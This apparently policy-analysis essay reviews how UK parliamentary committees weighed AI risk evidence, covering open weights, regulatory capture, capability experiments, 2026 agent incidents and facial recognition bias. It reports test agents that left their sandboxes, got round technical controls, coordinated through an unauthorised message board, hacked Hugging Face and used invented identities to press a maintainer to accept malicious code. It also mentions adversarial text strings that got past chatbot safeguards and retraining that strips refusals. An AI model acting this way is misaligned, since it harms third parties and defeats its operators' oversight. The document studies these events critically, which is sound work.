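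### The dispute over open models

The companies disagreed most sharply about open models. An LLM's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Anyone who has them and a powerful enough computer can run the model. OpenAI keeps the weights of a closed model such as GPT-4 on servers it controls, and users send their questions there. OpenAI can therefore see what people ask, refuse some requests, ban a customer or switch the model off. Meta let people download the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, and after that it could not monitor, restrict or switch off their copies.

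Google DeepMind told the Lords committee that once a model was openly available, people could get round any safeguard, and nobody could reverse the spread of its capabilities. The point about safeguards follows from Russell's account of how developers train a model to refuse, since someone who holds the weights can retrain it to comply. If researchers find a dangerous flaw after release, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone delete the old one. Russell's proposal to recall any model that crossed a red line would therefore not work for an open model, and any effective check would have to come before release.

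The companies that favoured openness, several of which gave evidence to the peers, were more worried about a few large firms controlling the technology. UK Parliament's records list the head of public policy at Stability AI, a British company that had released its image generator openly, as a witness at the inquiry's first hearing on 12 September 2023, and witnesses from Mozilla.ai and Hugging Face on 8 November. These companies had interests too, since Hugging Face runs the best-known website for downloading models.

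Their economic argument is that if a handful of American companies own all the capable models, a British business that builds on one has to accept the owner's prices and terms. The owner can also change the model without warning or start selling a rival product. With an open model, the business can adapt the software on its own computers and keep its customers' data there. Researchers can also study an open model without asking permission, and they can do more than look at its weights. McDermid had said that he would learn nothing from looking at two billion numbers, but in 2023 a group used open models to work out strings of meaningless text like those Russell described, then showed that the same strings got past the safeguards of closed models, including ChatGPT. Opponents of open weights could cite this result because the researchers had used them to develop the attack, and supporters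 could cite it because the attack had exposed a weakness in products that were supposed to be under control.

Google DeepMind was right that release cannot be undone, but this alone does not make a release dangerous. The danger depends on how much the model adds to what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and closed models whose safeguards they have broken. In 2023 the best open models added little, because they were weaker than the best closed ones. Irreversibility makes a misjudgement about this more serious, because the developer cannot withdraw the model. Safety tests also have to allow for later improvements, since users can go on training the model and connecting it to new tools after testing ends.

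Google and Meta both had commercial reasons for their positions on free models, but those reasons don't show which company was right. A good free model undercuts companies that charge for theirs, so Google had reason to stress the dangers. Meta lost little by giving away what its rivals sold, and it gained thousands of outside developers who improved its software. But people can copy a free model's files whatever Google DeepMind's motives were for warning about the dangers.

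The Lords committee found a "credible security risk" in the rapid and uncontrollable spread of highly capable open models, because people might misuse them or they might malfunction. It still rejected a ban on open models as disproportionate and probably ineffective, since many of the files would sit on computers abroad and a ban would punish British firms that used harmless models. The committee asked AISI to find ways to identify and track models after release and to standardise the documents that developers publish with them. It also wanted AISI to review how far developers could safely publish the code, weights and training data of some kinds of model.

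This was a sensible answer to a dispute in which each side was partly right, but the remedies did not match the danger. Tracking can show where a model has gone but cannot bring it back. Only the review could have led to action before release, and the committee did not say what should happen if AISI found a model too dangerous to publish. The committee also treated openness as a scale. For example, a company can share a model with selected researchers or let businesses adapt it without releasing the weights. These arrangements keep some of the benefits of openness and still allow the company to withdraw the model.

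The Science Committee had described much the same trade-off in its interim report. It thought openly available code might promote transparency and innovation, while proprietary code might concentrate market power but make harms easier to regulate. Neither committee expected Britain to choose one kind of model over the other.

By November 2026 the dispute was no longer only between American companies. The Business Committee reported that Chinese developers were producing a growing number of open models, which were easy to adopt and difficult to control after release. It expected their low cost to speed up adoption worldwide, which could leave foreign systems embedded throughout the UK economy. In 2024 the Lords committee had judged it highly likely that increasingly capable open models would spread, and they did. A British licence would give the government leverage over companies that want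 to sell closed models in Britain, but little over developers who give the weights away and may have no British customers to lose. The Business Committee nevertheless listed weak safeguards for irreversible release among the ten gaps it identified.

### Regulatory capture and conflicts of interest

The Lords committee suspected that developers of open and closed models were each seeking rules that would favour them. It described the risk of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules or their regulators to suit themselves, as "real and growing".

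A licence for frontier models could favour large companies. If the paperwork and testing cost £10 million, Microsoft could easily afford it, but a start-up with £5 million in the bank would have to close or sell itself to a larger company. Andreessen Horowitz warned the committee that large companies could use speculative claims about AI risk to win a government-protected cartel. It had invested in start-ups that such a licence would hurt, but its economic argument is sound. Still, a rule that helps large companies can be a good one. Russell and McDermid had no models to sell, and both wanted checks before release. The Lords committee tried to meet both concerns by asking for compulsory tests of high-risk models while telling ministers not to stifle providers of low-risk open ones. It also wanted competition to become an explicit aim of AI policy.

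Companies can also gain influence without asking for favours, because officials who need their help have a reason to be polite about them. The companies knew more than officials did about frontier models and employed many of the people who understood them. AISI needed their permission to test a model before release. The Business Committee pointed out in 2026 that AISI still depended on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee access to new models or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

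The Lords committee recommended mostly procedural remedies. It wanted the department to measure how new policies affected competition, invite outsiders to challenge its thinking, train officials in the technology, and consult publicly on technical standards. It also asked the government to describe publicly the kinds of steps taken to deal with conflicts of interest among people in prominent AI posts, and to confirm within six months of each appointment that those steps were complete. The committee accepted that some conflicts were unavoidable if the government wanted expertise from business. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government taskforce that became AISI, was an investor in AI companies before he took the job, and few people without such a background would have known the field as well.

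Ministers defended their wider record that spring by citing spending that included £1.5 billion on computing over a decade and £100 million on AISI. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and Lord Petitgas, Sunak's business adviser, had also convened an AI Opportunity Forum, where leading businesses discussed how to encourage the use of AI. Such forums are a normal way to make industrial policy, but this one gave large companies another route to ministers.

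Stowell wrote back to Donelan on 2 May 2024, the day the government's response appeared. Her strongest complaint was about copyright. She contrasted the money and prime ministerial attention that AISI had received with the government's failed talks between technology companies and rights holders, and argued that inaction in practice endorsed what the technology companies were doing. Her argument also applies to safety, because a company that the existing rules suit can benefit from the government's delay in changing them without having captured the regulator.

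Conflicts of interest came up again in 2026, when Anthropic appointed Matt Clifford, a technology investor, to what the Science Committee's chair, Onwurah, called a global lobbying role. Clifford had answered the committee's questions on 8 November 2023 as the prime minister's representative for the Bletchley Park summit, according to UK Parliament's transcript, and he later advised the prime minister on AI. Since before that hearing he had chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it related to AI, and he intended to keep that post while working for Anthropic. In her letter to Narayan of 4 September, Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest".

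Onwurah asked what assessment the government had made before letting Clifford keep both posts. Ministers had not published the kind of statement the Lords committee wanted, which would have answered this. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal (staying out of particular decisions). Recusal works well enough when a research agency is deciding whether to give one company a grant, but it does less to keep information from passing between jobs. The chair of ARIA may learn what dozens of researchers are working on long before they publish, and would still know it in another job. Onwurah asked, too, how the government would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, whether or not anyone intended to pass it on.

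Like Clifford, Lord Booth-Smith moved from Downing Street to Anthropic. He was Sunak's chief of staff when the government founded AISI. *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's announced witness list for its October hearing, gives him as Anthropic's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The worry is that people who hold such posts now may favour companies that could later hire them. Nothing suggests that either man did Anthropic a favour while he worked for a prime minister.

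### The hearing of 13 October 2026

The Business Committee questioned three panels, the first of which included former OpenAI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler as well as former Anthropic staff. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about advanced AI, and Adler is chief scientist of Guidelight AI Standards.

Kokotajlo told the MPs that companies were building ever more powerful models without knowing how to control them, and that the industry's tolerance of risk was "catastrophically high", as Koopman (2026) reported in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*. He had resigned because he no longer believed that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it tried to create superintelligence. He said that he had felt pressure to soften his public statements, and that the company had blocked publication of some internal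 research and forecasts. Adler described resistance inside OpenAI to calling the technology "dangerous", and added that what people call it does not change whether it is dangerous.

Kokotajlo's view of the danger is an expert opinion, much like Cohen's or Russell's, and his old job does not make it correct. But his account of blocked research describes events that he was in a position to know about and outsiders were not. It is also specific enough for the committee to check by asking OpenAI which papers it had stopped and why, and comparing the answer with what others who worked there remember. If the account is right, it also affects how much weight to give the research that AI companies do publish, because outsiders see only what the companies have approved.

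When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, even though this put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June that year, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and the risks that worried the signatories were not illegal. The Business Committee later listed whistleblower protection among its ten gaps.

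His willingness to lose the money is good evidence that he meant what he said, but not that he was right, since people have given up fortunes for mistaken beliefs. A committee that invites people who resigned over safety will also hear from worried people. Colleagues who looked at the same models and felt reassured mostly stayed, and the company decides which of them speak in public. Others may have been worried but signed the agreement. Whatever unanimity the panel showed is therefore no guide to how opinion is divided inside the companies.

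Adler, who left OpenAI in late 2024, acknowledged that its culture might have changed since. According to Koopman, one of the former OpenAI researchers also told MPs about an Anthropic employee who had considered a five per cent chance of AI plotting against humanity. This account is second-hand, from someone at a different company, so it is useful mainly as something to ask Anthropic about.

The Business Committee also invited Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Byrne confirmed the invitation. Others in the industry disputed Coxon's claims. He is not on the witness list for 13 October, but he testified before New York City Council on 5 October, where another former insider called the loss of human control "more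 likely than not".

The MPs immediately put the former employees' evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The companies had known for three weeks what kind of questions to expect, and the announced list had them sending mainly policy executives, who are better placed to discuss legislation than laboratory work. They did not offer a common defence. The Business Committee's account quotes Byrne on "disarray among the tech giants" over the rules needed to keep people safe. Byrne was not a neutral observer, since he had told Koopman in September that voluntary self-regulation was unlikely to last as a safeguard. Still, disagreement over the rules undermines any claim that the industry has settled on adequate standards by itself, because companies that followed the same standards could easily have said what they were.

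At the hearing in New York, representatives of the same four companies could not say how big the risk was (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*). They were probably being honest, since nobody has a reliable method for calculating it. But a company's general assurance that it has the risk under control is hard to accept when it cannot say how much risk remains.

The former employees' evidence seems to have influenced the committee. Its report begins discussing danger by stating that frontier AI is advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. The footnote cites answers between questions 6 and 23, early in the inquiry's evidence. The former employees spoke first, so the statement is probably based largely on what they said. They were well qualified to give that opinion, but a reader who skips the footnote could mistake it for a measurement.

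### When a company sounds the alarm

An AI company can benefit from warning a committee that its product is dangerous, as well as from saying that it is safe. A warning can seem more trustworthy because it appears to go against the company's interest. But when a company says its model could transform the world or destroy it, investors can take this as a sign that the model is powerful. Such warnings can also help the company recruit staff who care about safety, and they support the case for licences that smaller rivals could not afford. They may also lead to regulation that delays the company's own products. The committees could not tell from motives alone which claims were true, so they needed evidence that someone outside the company had checked.

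An exchange of letters on 4 December 2026 shows how hard such evidence is to get. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, had used Anthropic's internal data to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If AI helps to build better AI, capabilities could grow faster than people can test them. Byrne had asked Anthropic for the full, unredacted report. White's reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), summarised the findings. Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that the use of AI in research accounted for most of the acceleration.

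White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, said that the company broadly agreed and called the findings serious. An independent organisation had examined the warning, which made it much better evidence than an executive's opinion. The warning was also flattering, since a doubling in research speed reflects well on a company. But White refused to hand over the full report. She wrote that the missing passages were commercially sensitive and could help other developers to move faster. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify.

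Her reason can be understood in two ways, because keeping the information secret might slow a dangerous race and would certainly protect Anthropic's lead in it. Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, wrote that the refusal reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety, and asked for the full report in confidence. A confidential copy would not help other developers unless it leaked, so Anthropic could no longer use either reason to refuse without also arguing that MPs could not keep a secret. Byrne gave the company until 11 December.

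## Experiments and incidents the committees relied on

A published experiment gives a committee stronger evidence than a witness's word, because others can examine its methods. The Lords committee described three ways AI might cause a catastrophe: a biological or chemical release, destructive cyber tools, and a failure of critical infrastructure. It cited three experiments from 2023 in its account of the first two, and none for the third. OpenAI had told the committee that scientific measurement of the risks from frontier systems was "still nascent", so few experiments were available to cite.

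### Chatbots and dangerous biology

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an hour-long classroom exercise that became the committee's main evidence on biology. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), devised the exercise, which took place there. Three groups of three or four people, none with a technical background in the life sciences, asked chatbots such as GPT-4 how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots only occasionally refused to answer. They named four viruses that specialists also consider among the most threatening, pointed to published laboratory methods, and gave advice on suppliers and outside help.

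The researchers still concluded that chatbots could not guide a novice through every step of causing a pandemic, certainly not in an hour. They thought none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic, but attributed this mostly to gaps in public knowledge about viruses. They predicted that LLMs would make dangerous viruses widely accessible as soon as scientists identified them, which is a stronger forecast than a one-hour exercise with three groups can support.

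The main weakness is that no group did the exercise with the internet alone, so the results don't show what the chatbots added. Participants could also use search engines on their own devices during the hour. A better test would give some novices the internet and others the internet plus a chatbot, then have experts mark the plans without knowing who wrote which. According to *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), which appeared the same month, it was still unclear whether LLMs taught such subjects better than search engines did. There were reasons to expect they eventually would, since a chatbot can combine many sources, explain them at the reader's level and mention a problem the reader did not know to ask about.

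Soice and colleagues acknowledged that their work was a qualitative exercise, that they kept no detailed records and that they relied on what each group reported at the end. They also argued that it hardly mattered that participants had run out of time to ask for help with the laboratory work, because the published instructions were already so detailed. This weakens their own case, because if the instructions were that detailed, much of the danger lay in them, and a determined person could find them without a chatbot.

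The Lords committee reported the chatbots' answers accurately but did not mention that about ten people in one MIT class had obtained them. The class attempted no laboratory work, and the committee accepted that releasing a pathogen would take some expertise, access to materials and probably sophisticated facilities, as well as information. Its suggestion that hostile states might find the models attractive is less convincing, because a state can hire virologists.

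The scale of the harm is easier to accept. In one illustration, the MIT researchers assumed that a released virus had a five per cent chance of starting a pandemic and estimated a million deaths on average. This implies about 20 million deaths if a pandemic occurred, far above the committee's threshold of 1,000. The scenario's importance therefore depends almost entirely on its likelihood, which the exercise did not measure.

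### A chemistry agent as evidence of limits

The committee cited a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, and a chemistry experiment to support its statement that a release would still need expertise and facilities. In the experiment, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) connected GPT-4 to 18 tools, including web search, reaction-planning software and an IBM robotic laboratory. They named the system ChemCrow and tested it on 14 use cases, as described in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*.

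ChemCrow planned how to make an insect repellent and three known catalysts in response to short requests, and the robot made all four. When the robot's software rejected a procedure, ChemCrow revised the instructions until they were valid. Expert chemists strongly preferred ChemCrow's answers to those of GPT-4 alone, especially on harder tasks, although GPT-4 did better on some easy ones that it could answer from memory.

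The researchers did not compare ChemCrow with a person using a search engine, and web search was one of its own tools. They had developed the tasks with chemists to test the use of chemistry tools, which favoured ChemCrow because it had those tools. They did not try to make anything like a weapon, and they had built ChemCrow to stop if a request involved a known controlled chemical.

The ChemCrow experiment was weak evidence for the committee's caveat. It used a sophisticated laboratory, but the researchers never tested whether someone could manage without one, and they presented ChemCrow as a way to lower barriers for non-experts. A reader could equally cite the experiment as evidence that software was starting to replace expertise.

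A side result supports the caveat better. The researchers also had GPT-4 mark the answers, and it rated its own fluent but often wrong ones higher, while the human chemists spotted the errors. A novice would have much the same difficulty as GPT-4. At MIT, the chatbots failed to mention one serious obstacle to making one of the viruses, and specialists had to point this out. So in 2023 a person still needed some expertise to know when a chatbot was wrong.

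### Agents and destructive cyber tools

The third experiment examined whether AI could act without a person directing it. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested for what they called autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning an agent's ability to make money, buy more computing power, copy itself onto new machines, and change its approach when a plan failed. The researchers worked at METR, the nonprofit that later studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

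Researchers built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave each the same 12 tasks. The easiest task was to find a password in a set of files. One of the hardest was to obtain a student's university login with a fraudulent email. The student had agreed to take part, and the researchers intercepted the emails and replied as the student.

The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the login task, one agent took more than a hundred actions and wrote a personalised email, but it had researched someone else with the same name. The researchers concluded that their agents were far from being able to replicate on their own. They had chosen tasks easier than replication, so an agent that failed most of them was very unlikely to be able to replicate. Passing all 12 would not have shown that an agent could.

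The results were reassuring only about those four agents. Each agent tried each task once, and the researchers warned that other people could build better agents from the same models. They also said their tests gave no good assurance about the next generation of models. They did not compare the agents with people using internet search, but this matters less here than in the biology exercise, because they were testing whether an agent could do a whole job by itself, not how much it could help a person.

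The Lords committee used this study more carefully than the other two. The committee said that agents able to roam the internet, carry out sophisticated attacks and improve themselves did not yet exist, but that researchers were making progress on the components and sudden leaps were possible. All of this is consistent with what Kinniment and colleagues wrote.

The committee had less evidence for the rest of the cyber scenario. It cited a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about a possible breakthrough at OpenAI to support its claim that the next generation of LLMs might be capable of much more advanced malicious activity. The idea that self-improvement might snowball resembles a passage in Kinniment and colleagues' introduction about what replicating systems might do, but they did not test it. Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security firm NCC Group, had told the peers that LLMs had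 so far made attacks more efficient and easier to start, but had not brought a game-changing leap in capability.

The committee also did not explain how such tools would cause damage on a catastrophic scale. It set the financial threshold at £10 billion, but its own example of a costly attack, WannaCry in 2017, cost the National Health Service £92 million, less than one per cent of that. An attack that shut down hospitals or power stations for weeks could cost far more or kill people, but an agent would need more than the ability to copy itself to cause one.

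### Infrastructure failure

In the committee's last scenario, operators connect a model to a water, gas or electricity system, or to software that supplies one, and the model suddenly fails. Military planning and intelligence systems might be vulnerable in the same way. Engineers might struggle to fix the fault because they can't trace how an LLM reaches its output. McDermid's evidence supports this last point.

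For the earlier steps, the committee cited a paper on large language models (LLMs) in intelligence analysis, an article about military planning, and guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre. These sources discuss how organisations might use LLMs or protect their systems. The committee cited no test or accident in which an LLM had brought down a public service.

The scenario in which an AI model fails while connected to an infrastructure system had the weakest evidence, but it may be the easiest to prevent. Someone has to connect the model without providing a backup, and a regulator can forbid the connection or require a backup. The scenario also doesn't depend on models becoming much more capable. A mediocre model can fail in an important job, so tests of the best models' capabilities would give little warning. A government would learn more by finding out which models infrastructure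 companies already use.

### What later tests found

The models in these experiments are now long out of date. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), AISI has tested their successors on a larger scale and published its first public overview, drawing on two years of tests, on 18 December 2025.

The AI Security Institute found that models had first matched its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and now exceeded it by up to 60 per cent. By late 2024 models could also write experimental protocols that assessors judged accurate, and later work showed that the protocols were feasible in a real laboratory. These results go well beyond what the MIT groups had time to try, and make it more plausible that a chatbot could supply some of the expertise the Lords committee had treated as a barrier. However, comparing a model with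 experts does not measure how much more a novice gains from it than from a search engine, and a novice with a good protocol would still need to obtain the materials.

In the same tests, the best systems could complete software tasks that would take a human expert over an hour. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also covers simplified tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers. These tests are close successors to Kinniment and colleagues' tasks.

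The AI Security Institute's (AISI) results on hacking have changed fastest. AISI measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, then finds the longest tasks that a model completes reliably. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task leading models complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, its estimate had been eight months. The revision raised the implied yearly growth in task length from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Narayan later rounded the 4.7 months to five for the Commons.

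AISI warned that its curve described past results imperfectly and was not a prediction. Two models it tested in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than the curve implied, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, tested models with help from ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The two estimates are close, but both rely on the length of test tasks, which may be a poor guide to what an agent can do against an actively defended network.

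AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises an international scientific review, which found that AI agents could identify 77 per cent of real software vulnerabilities in controlled settings. Attackers can use this ability to break into software and defenders can use it to make repairs, so the figure alone does not show which side gains more. The review also found that criminals and state-associated groups were already using general-purpose AI.

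The Lords committee said its view of catastrophic risk might change as open models spread. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the best open model was four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months in its earlier internal tests. A closed model's safeguards may therefore restrict access to a dangerous ability for only about half a year before people can download an open model with a similar ability.

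### The agent incidents of 2026

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that agents in a routine hacking test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to learn what the models could do.

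Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quoted AISI's figures. AISI had run one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs (about eight per cent) an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. Calculating how much more prone Mythos 5 was to such actions would also require the number of runs for each model.

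In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, then used invented online identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI knew of no real-world harm, the legal news service Out-Law reported, but it had never before seen such severe unprompted deception aimed at a real person.

Onwurah's letter to Narayan was about another July incident, in which several OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, the agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board.

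On 7 September, Narayan gave the Commons a general account of the summer's incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported cases. Agents had got round technical controls, entered real systems they were not supposed to reach, and tried to get people to do things the agents' operators had not intended. In one case, hundreds of agents had coordinated over several days. He named no victims and did not say which company's agents had done what, so MPs could not have judged the companies from his statement alone.

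Narayan also told MPs to consider the circumstances of the incidents, which all happened during testing or development, sometimes with reduced safeguards. Some operators had configured the environment wrongly or set a task impossible to complete as instructed. Some models had been told they were in a simulation and continued to act as if they were after they reached the real internet. He thought existing good practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents.

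These details make it harder to conclude that the agents were trying to escape human control, since several seem to have taken a badly designed task too far. But they are less reassuring about the operators. AISI exists to test dangerous models, and it is part of the same government that runs the NCSC, which publishes the good practice. If AISI could get this wrong, an ordinary business could too. Narayan also acknowledged that the affected organisations had all met their own countries' cybersecurity standards, so following the current rules had not been enough to protect them.

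Late that month OpenAI said that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites, and that it was still reviewing how its agents used the internet during training and testing (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites*, 2026). By November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had reported that agents had accessed government systems as well as breaking out of tests. Its report's summary presents the incidents chiefly as damaging public trust, which the committee thought would slow the adoption of AI. The evidence supports this more modest reading better than it supports treating the incidents as proof that a catastrophe is near.

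### What incidents add to laboratory tests

A test of ability is often poor evidence of how an agent will behave when it has a choice. In 2023 Kinniment and colleagues overrode their agents' refusals because they wanted to measure what the agents could do, not what they were inclined to do. The AISI agent that invented false identities had not been instructed to deceive anyone, so its behaviour is some evidence of inclination, at least with some filters disabled.

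An incident can also reveal a danger that nobody thought to test for. A researcher who gives one agent a list of tasks will not discover that hundreds of agents can organise themselves. Kinniment and colleagues intercepted emails before they reached anyone, but AISI's agents dealt with a real maintainer, whose refusal shows that ordinary human checks can still work. The incident also tested AISI, whose security staff found the problem from traffic leaving the building's systems. AISI has since promised to monitor its tests in real time.

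MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reported that AISI saw "a shift in the risk landscape" because harm could now arise without anyone deliberately misusing a model. The Lords committee's biological scenario starts with a malicious person, so controls on who may use a model could help prevent it. Those controls would not have stopped AISI's incident, because the people running the models were authorised researchers trying to make AI safer.

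However, incidents are a poor guide to how often such failures happen. AISI found that 10 of 122 runs went wrong, but those runs covered only one challenge under unusual conditions, and nobody knows how often agents elsewhere have done the same unnoticed. Companies choose what to disclose unless the law requires them to report incidents, which the Business Committee wants it to do. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), METR's president similarly told a subcommittee that it is critical for policymakers to have reliable information about what people have actually observed.

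The incidents were also far smaller than the disasters in the Lords report. AISI stopped its agents once it noticed them, so its case was not a loss of control. For the Lords committee's cyber scenario to happen in full, an agent would have to cause damage on a national scale before anyone stopped it.

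## Evidence of harms already happening

The committees could check claims about present harms against tests of working systems, police and charity records, and estimates of what crimes cost. If a witness says that facial recognition is unfair to black people, MPs can ask how many mistakes the software made and whom it misidentified. They cannot get similar counts for a disaster that has never happened. But the figures varied in quality, and several covered crimes that AI might make worse without showing how much AI had contributed.

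### Live facial recognition

The Science Committee's best measurements concerned the Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition. Officers set up cameras on a van in a busy place. Software compares each passing face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for and alerts officers to possible matches.

The Met and South Wales Police had commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a publicly funded measurement institute, to test the software, which the Japanese company NEC makes. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes how volunteers walked among the crowds at five real deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. Researchers later replayed the video against watchlists containing the volunteers and up to 178,000 other faces, with equal numbers from each demographic group. The largest list was more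 than ten times the usual size, which helped expose rare errors.

The software scores how alike two faces are and raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more people on the watchlist. At the default threshold of 0.6, with a watchlist of 10,000, the software recognised 89 per cent of the volunteers on the list and wrongly flagged about one in 6,000 people who were not on it. Earlier versions recognised 72 per cent and wrongly flagged one in 1,000. The software recognised black women least often, but the differences by ethnicity and sex were small enough to be due to chance. It recognised only 83 per cent of people under 20, partly because taller people hid them from the cameras on a crowded day.

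The racial gap appeared in the false alerts, and only at low thresholds. With the largest watchlist, the software misidentified nobody at 0.64, one volunteer at 0.62 and seven at 0.60. At 0.58 and 0.56 it made more errors, and it misidentified black volunteers more often than Asian or white ones, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. Marion Oswald, a legal academic at the Alan Turing Institute and Northumbria University, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 24 May 2023 that 22 of the 33 people misidentified at 0.56 were black. Mansfield advised the police to use a threshold of 0.6 or above where they could.

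The police and their critics drew different conclusions from the same study. *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, a police web page, stressed that at some settings the software showed no statistically significant difference between groups. Big Brother Watch (2023), which campaigns against surveillance, replied that the study confirmed "significant race and sex biases" and merely told the police how to reduce them. Mansfield's main findings support the claim about race at low thresholds but show no significant difference between men and women.

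The police were right about the statistics, but seven people are too few to show that the software is fair at a threshold of 0.6, because a real difference between groups could easily go unnoticed in so small a number. Mansfield himself told the MPs that no test could ever prove there was no bias. The stronger argument for the higher threshold is that it produces so few false alerts that they would harm few people in any group.

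Lindsey Chiswick, the Met's director of intelligence, defended the system by citing its recent record. The Met had sent out its vans six times so far in 2023, including three at the King's coronation. Those deployments had produced four correct alerts, no false ones and two arrests. Dawn Butler, a Labour member, asked whether it was true that 81 per cent of the people the system flagged were innocent. Chiswick said she did not recognise the figure.

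A figure like Butler's could be consistent with a very low error rate, because hers is a percentage of alerts and the error rate is a percentage of all faces scanned. Suppose 60,000 people walk past the cameras and three of them are on the watchlist. At one error in 6,000, the software would wrongly flag about ten people. Even if it also spotted all three people on the watchlist, ten of the 13 alerts, or 77 per cent, would be wrong. Butler gave no source or dates for her figure, and Chiswick did not say how many faces the vans had scanned, so the MPs could not tell whether six outings without a false alert were better than they should have expected.

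Chiswick also said that officers look at each match and decide whether to stop anyone. Butler described a case near Oxford Circus in January 2022 in which this review did not catch an error. Police stopped someone after a false alert and, she said, carried out biometric checks even after the person had shown identification. Chiswick did not have the details of the case. Oswald thought officers would find it hard to judge a match unless they understood the system's settings and likely errors.

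Mansfield used a balanced watchlist in his test, and he warned that below 0.6 the system's fairness would depend partly on who was on the real list. Chiswick told the MPs that the Met had no demographic breakdown of its watchlists because it deleted each one within 24 hours. This protects the privacy of the people listed, but makes it difficult to check whether the police search for some groups more than others.

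In its interim report, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee included Mansfield's statement that, as far as he knew, the Met had not been using the biased settings. It also included a contrary claim from the campaign group Big Brother Watch, and did not decide between them. Big Brother Watch had seen documents showing that the Met often used thresholds below 0.6, and as low as 0.55, in 2017 and 2018. It also pointed out that the Met's policy still seemed to let it vary the threshold. The old settings are weak evidence about the Met's practice in 2023, since it was using earlier software then. The policy is a better reason for concern, because the reassuring results applied only at 0.6 and above.

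Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, warned the MPs against generalising from one version of one product at particular settings. Later tests supported his warning. Mansfield had found that NEC's software made no errors in retrospective searches, in which police compare a still image with a database. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) then used data from the same 2022 volunteers to test a different company's software, which runs such searches on the Police National Database, and found bias. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners said that if nobody had suffered as a result, this was "more by luck than design", according to the technology news site DIGIT. The government asked the police inspectorate to investigate, according to *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*.

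Big Brother Watch's main objection to live facial recognition is that it checks the identity of everyone who walks past, whether or not the police suspect them of anything. Even a system that made no mistakes would still do this. NPL can measure error rates, but Parliament has to decide whether the police should be scanning crowds at all.

### Faked voices and images

The Science Committee had less evidence on faked recordings. Paul Fleming, general secretary of the actors' union Equity, described how someone could make a video of a politician saying something the politician had never said. The committee also warned that criminals could use a cloned voice to get past banks' telephone voice checks. Neither example showed how often people were using AI in these ways.

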